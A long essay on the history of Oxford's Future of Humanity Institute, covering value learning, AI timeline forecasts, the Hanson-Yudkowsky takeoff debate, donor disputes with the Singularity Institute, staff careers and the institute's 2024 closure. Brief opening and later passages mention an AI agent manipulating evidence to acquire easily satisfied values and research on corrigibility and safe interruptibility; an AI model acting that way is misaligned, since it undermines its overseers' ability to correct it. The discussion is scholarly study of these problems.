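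An agent might also influence the evidence so that it learns values that are easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) used indifference to remove that incentive, combining his idea with Dewey's in one design. According to *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, Dewey's paper was the main work on value learning in AI safety.

### How hard, and how soon?

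Putting AI first makes less sense if human-level AI is centuries away. One popular argument that it will come sooner is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this argument leaves out an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Human existence alone may therefore be weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

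Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

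Some philosophers would deny that the selection effect matters. They think people should favour theories that imply more observers like themselves, and so should think it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily. But someone who reasons this way would keep believing that intelligence evolves easily even if all the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that does not depend on this view.

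They found some evidence in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. The selection effect guarantees that people will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find it in octopuses.

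The timing of evolution also supports the case. Hanson compared evolution to picking a series of locks within an hour. If someone succeeds, each of the hardest locks will have taken about the same time on average, and about that much time will be left at the end. Humans appeared after more than four billion years, when the Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left. That suggests fewer than eight very improbable steps, with at most one of them since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

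Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakened but did not destroy the evolutionary argument. This seems right, although by late 2026 the abilities of AI systems are much better evidence than octopus intelligence.

FHI also polled participants at the Winter Intelligence Conference. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. Many thought extremely good and extremely bad results were both quite likely. Of the 32 people who answered a question about its design, 8 expected the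 first such system to be very close to a biological brain, as in whole brain emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom said that these results should be treated with great caution because the group was small and had chosen to attend. But the respondents' estimates were probably too late. One respondent predicted human-level AI within five years of AI matching the best human mathematicians, and AI has become far better at mathematics since. Human-level AI in the survey's sense had not arrived by late 2026, but after so much progress, an even chance by 2050 looks cautious.

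*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined how accurate predictions about AI have been. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Most commonly, these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before they die.

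They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong worked out new figures by profession:

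| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, though the data are sparse. People who work on general AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong described a later paper with Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh that again found that expert judgement about dates was poor.

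People keep predicting that AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is a good reason to distrust the prediction but does not make it false every time. Someone who made it in 2010 expected AI between 2025 and 2035, which looks quite reasonable in late 2026.

### Hanson's dissent

Hanson thought that AI could transform the world, but he doubted that one system would suddenly pull ahead of all the others. He debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the exchange in a book, with contributions from Shulman.

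Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to make better tools. Such a company could grow faster and faster until it owned everything only if it outpaced all other firms together, because it buys most of what it needs from them and they are also improving. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team's inventions included the mouse, but other people copied and developed them, and Engelbart did not take over the computer industry.

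The same reasoning applies to AI. A machine that is much better than any person at research still has to compete with a whole economy of specialists, who trade with each other and have AI of their own. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and useful ideas tend to spread. Farming and industry each greatly sped up economic growth, but no single farm or factory left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected brain emulations to speed up growth enormously too, and he expected the gains to be spread across many owners again.

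If he is right, the case for putting AI first is weaker. People could learn from the failures of early systems, and competitors and laws could restrain any one of them, so it would matter less whether a few researchers in Oxford had worked out the right utility function in advance.

Yudkowsky replied that humans had already done what Hanson thought unlikely. Their brains are not very different from those of other apes, yet they took over the planet, and chimpanzees could not copy the improvement or trade for it. He also thought the comparison with companies was incomplete, because better tools did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains, while an AI that improved its own design would get better at making the next improvement.

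This reply shows that a sudden lead is possible, but not that it is likely, since AI companies can copy each other far more easily than chimpanzees can copy people. Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with the history of accelerating growth but wrote that he did not place much weight on it, so it could not settle the dispute for him either. Events up to late 2026 look more like Hanson's picture, with several companies close together at the front and Chinese developers some months behind. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and the leading companies have only begun to hand that work over.

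## The dispute over what the staff achieved, and their later careers

In 2011 several potential donors publicly asked what FHI would do with their money. Most cared mainly about AI, so they saw FHI's choice between studying many risks and putting AI first as a question of value for money.

### What another researcher was worth

The argument began under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), a post on LessWrong about how much good a donor could do by paying for papers on AI safety. Its author assumed that one researcher, chosen at random, would have the key insight behind the first advanced AI, and that humanity would survive only if that researcher took safety seriously. Let A be the probability that somebody creates such an AI, R the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would convince, and C the cost of a paper. Each dollar then reduces the risk of extinction by

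A × R / (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

With seven billion people alive, that comes to about 21 expected lives per dollar. The author wrote "a little over two", apparently because of an arithmetic error, and found even that figure suspiciously high.

Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who worries about safety still doesn't know how to build a safe AI. He argued that if that researcher gave up a dangerous project, somebody else would finish another one a little later, so persuading academics would delay a dangerous AI only briefly. Another commenter replied that the real benefit would be getting university researchers to work on the safety problem, since there are far more of them than the Singularity Institute could ever employ. If Yudkowsky was right, even a very productive group at Oxford would achieve little by publishing papers.

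Shulman pointed out that FHI already turned donations into papers on these subjects, at about $200,000 for a two-year post. A sceptical reader asked whether extra donations would do the same. As far as this reader could tell, only Bostrom, Sandberg and perhaps Hanson did research related to AI risk, so well under half of any new money would go to it.

Bostrom replied in the same discussion that FHI had to chase academic grants, a remark Sandberg later quoted. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held the less relevant work against FHI. He thought a high fraction of unrestricted gifts would pay for research that supporters of the Singularity Institute would value. The fraction might even exceed one, because FHI's conferences and discussions also drew outside researchers into the field. But he admitted that much depended on whom he could recruit. FHI might have to choose between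 a weaker researcher who had long worked on these problems and a slightly stronger one who might pursue something irrelevant.

Shulman's own estimate was less flattering. He guessed that FHI got one researcher as valuable as Sandberg or Ord for every two or three people it hired, and that some hires had done essentially nothing relevant to existential risk. At $200,000 per post for the first two years, getting one such researcher cost a donor $400,000 to $600,000. Shulman expected the cost to fall later, as the good researchers stayed and the others left.

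Sandberg, who worked at FHI, gives a similar figure. He thinks FHI offered to extend the contracts of about 30 per cent of the people it hired over its whole history. Dismissing anyone from the university was almost impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on people who might not work out. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since a good researcher might leave early for a permanent job elsewhere, but they suggest that Shulman was not being unfair.

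In a later discussion under *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Shulman named Hillerbrand, Roache, Armstrong and Mandelbaum as examples of what a donor might get, and called them "some hits and some misses" in terms of existential risk. He didn't say which were which. Hillerbrand, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, and Armstrong look like hits, and Mandelbaum looks like a miss. Roache is harder to place because she wrote mostly about enhancement but also helped with the work on catastrophes.

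David Althaus, the reader who had estimated FHI's budget from its donations, made the harshest criticism of the staff. He called Mandelbaum's publications "rather ivory-tower", giving the example of a paper on John Locke's answer to the old puzzle of whether a blind person who gained sight could recognise shapes known only by touch. He said similar things about Roache, and thought Ćirković's work was mainly theoretical physics. He was right about Mandelbaum but wrong about Ćirković, who had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and was first author on *Anthropic Shadow*.

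### Waste, or the price of being at Oxford?

Critics and defenders agreed on many of the facts but differed over whether FHI could have done its useful work without doing the rest. Sandberg writes that in the early years its members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. On the ENHANCE project they tried to deliver what the European Union had paid for while protecting time for the questions they cared about most. On this view, the enhancement work that FHI did for the money helped make its other research possible.

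Later events partly support Bostrom's claim that the problem was money. FHI's income rose sharply after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI used this funding, which Sandberg describes as unrestricted, to build up teams on AI governance and biological risks, which is roughly what a donor worried about existential risk would have wanted. But it still had trouble finding suitable people. Many applicants seemed too attached to narrow topics, so in 2018 it started a two-year programme to train young researchers itself. More money in 2010 would probably have produced more relevant work, but FHI would still have had trouble finding people to do it.

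Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, which competed with FHI for donors, thought the two organisations did different jobs. FHI could use Oxford's name to win credibility and funding, and it produced peer-reviewed papers, academic books and conferences. The Singularity Institute had no university to satisfy, so it could attract people by more unusual methods, such as Yudkowsky's novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. Muehlhauser was glad to work at the more flexible of the two, but said he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published as much original and important work as quickly as FHI.

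His view has held up fairly well. For example, Armstrong later worked with researchers from the renamed Singularity Institute on *Corrigibility*, which examines the flaws in his utility indifference method. If donors had funded only one of the two groups, that collaboration might not have happened.

### Sotala's comparison

Sotala published his comparison on 25 September 2011 to help him decide where to donate. He counted concrete results and ignored successes in fundraising and hiring. He used FHI's report on its achievements, but the Singularity Institute had no such report, so he relied mostly on its blog.

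| 2008–2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 papers |
| Citations to them | 59 | 1 |
| Book chapters | 34 | Not listed |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Income | About $711,000 for October 2008 to September 2009, inferred from donations | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

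He concluded that FHI's accomplishments seemed "a lot more impressive overall", though FHI was less focused on AI.

The citation count is less decisive than it looks because one paper received most of the citations. *Cognitive Enhancement* had 39 of the 59, *Probing the Improbable* had 5, and the other 20 articles shared the remaining 15. Sotala noted that a draft of *Cognitive Enhancement* had been on Bostrom's website since 2006, giving it a head start. Without that paper, the articles had 20 citations. He also added 15 for the roadmap on brain emulation, which FHI had not listed, to reach 35.

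FHI's most cited paper was on enhancement, the subject its critics cared least about and one FHI was about to wind down. Althaus warned that the citation total could therefore mislead donors. Anyone who used citations to set FHI's priorities in 2010 would have recommended more work on enhancement and less on AI.

Citations were also a poor measure of the Singularity Institute's work. Between 2008 and 2010 its main product was probably Yudkowsky's "Sequences", about a million words of essays on reasoning and AI. Sotala thought the essays might have had more influence than all the papers from both organisations together, but he had no way to measure it. LessWrong, founded in 2009, had received over a million visitors by the end of 2010. Sotala credited the site to the Singularity Institute alone, although both organisations claimed it. Shulman described FHI's part as an endorsement, a link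 and Hanson's writing on the blog that preceded LessWrong.

Readers disagreed about how much popular attention was worth. One said that academic papers have an advantage because people can cite them and be taken seriously, but added that citations might seem more important than they were because they are "easier to count than converts". Shulman pointed out that close to a thousand people, including scientists, investors and talented students, had attended a recent Singularity Summit, the institute's annual public conference. He also thought much of FHI's press coverage consisted of a quotation on some side issue.

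The dates also distorted the comparison. By September 2011, papers from 2010 had had little time to collect citations. FHI's own list left out *Global Catastrophic Risks* and the conference that followed it, probably because both dated from July 2008, just before the two years its report covered. These were two of FHI's most important contributions to the study of existential risk, so Sotala's figures probably understated its work on the subject his readers cared about.

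Accounting for the budgets does not change the result much. If the Singularity Institute's income arrived evenly through each year, it received about $578,000 in the twelve months for which Althaus estimated FHI's budget at $711,000, roughly a quarter more. That estimate is shaky, though. FHI also had only two researchers for about half of the two years, while the Singularity Institute paid three people in both 2008 and 2009.

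Donors most needed to know what effect additional money would have, and they could not have learned this even from exact budgets. One reader imagined two organisations with the same budget and the same results, one of which had spent half its money on fundraising. That organisation must have been twice as effective with the rest, so an extra donation might do more good there. Sotala could compare what the two groups had done, but donors could infer little from this about what either would do next, especially as Yudkowsky had by then finished the Sequences.

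### Where the staff went

Another way to judge FHI's hires is by what they did over the following decade. This evidence is imperfect, since a talented person might have done just as well elsewhere, but it covers a much longer period than the record donors had in 2011.

Bostrom's career did most to change FHI's standing. According to Ough, Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman, who would later run OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well. He told Ough that he had not become more optimistic, and that he now preferred shorter projects because advanced AI was close.

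Armstrong kept working on AI safety. He wrote a short book for general readers, *Smarter Than Us* (2014), and worked with Laurent Orseau on AI systems that people can interrupt safely. By late 2024 he was chief mathematician of a start-up he had co-founded to develop safe AI. Dewey was still at FHI in October 2014 and later worked at Open Philanthropy on grants for AI safety.

Shulman kept writing with Bostrom, on AI and other subjects. In 2013, the two of them and Armstrong published a model of a race to build AI. A year later, Shulman and Bostrom wrote about choosing embryos for higher intelligence, a return to the subject of human enhancement. The Future of Humanity Institute also lists their *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) among its key papers.

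Ord did the most to bring the study of a range of risks to the public. His book *The Precipice* (2020) covers AI, climate change, engineered pandemics and other threats to humanity's future, and Sandberg calls it the first book on existential risk for a wide audience. British prime minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in his 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly, and Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. By late 2024 even Ord, FHI's best-known writer on risks in general, had moved towards AI and was working on its governance at the Oxford Martin School.

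Sandberg never specialised. He joined the board of ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after a global disaster. He, Ord and Drexler wrote a paper on why humans have found no sign of aliens. They argued that scientists know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that an empty universe should not be surprising. By late 2024 Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and was finishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book on what the laws of physics would allow an advanced civilisation to do.

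Ćirković's main subject was also the silence of the universe, and he wrote two books on it and related questions, *The Astrobiological Landscape* (2012) and *The Great Silence* (2018). This work may bear on humanity's survival, even if it looks like the kind of work that Althaus complained about. Hanson had argued in the 1990s that the silence could be a warning, because if something usually stops life from spreading through space, it may still lie ahead of humanity.

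The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director while still working for FHI, and Sandberg says he was instrumental in making the centre real. The two institutes had the same main subject but set their own agendas, and Sandberg says each learned from the other's approach. Few of FHI's researchers did as much as Ó hÉigeartaigh to make existential risk an academic field, though a donor who counted only papers in 2011 would have seen little value in paying for an administrator.

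In April 2014 Beckstead (2014) asked Ó hÉigeartaigh what FHI had achieved in the previous few years. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might be biased. Ó hÉigeartaigh first listed *Superintelligence*, which was not yet published, and Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He then listed progress on AI risk by Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Dewey, Shulman and himself.

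Three of the early fellows made their careers in philosophy at other institutions. Roache went to Royal Holloway, University of London, and wrote a book about swearing. Mandelbaum became a professor at the City University of New York, and Hillerbrand became one at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where she works on the philosophy of technology.

### The closure

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. FHI had wanted to hire more people in 2011 but lacked the funds, whereas now much of the £13.3 million grant went unspent because it could not hire. Many of its researchers left. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

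FHI's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg, more harshly, describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The university gave no specific reason in public. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considered how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Another statement, in the student newspaper Cherwell's report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024), called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Both statements praised FHI's contribution to its field. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI.

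A scandal had also damaged FHI's reputation. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he went back to work. Bostrom says that when he later asked, the university told him the email had played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

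Former staff accept some of the blame. Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its training programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. These accounts make it hard to attribute the closure to the Faculty's hostility alone. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.
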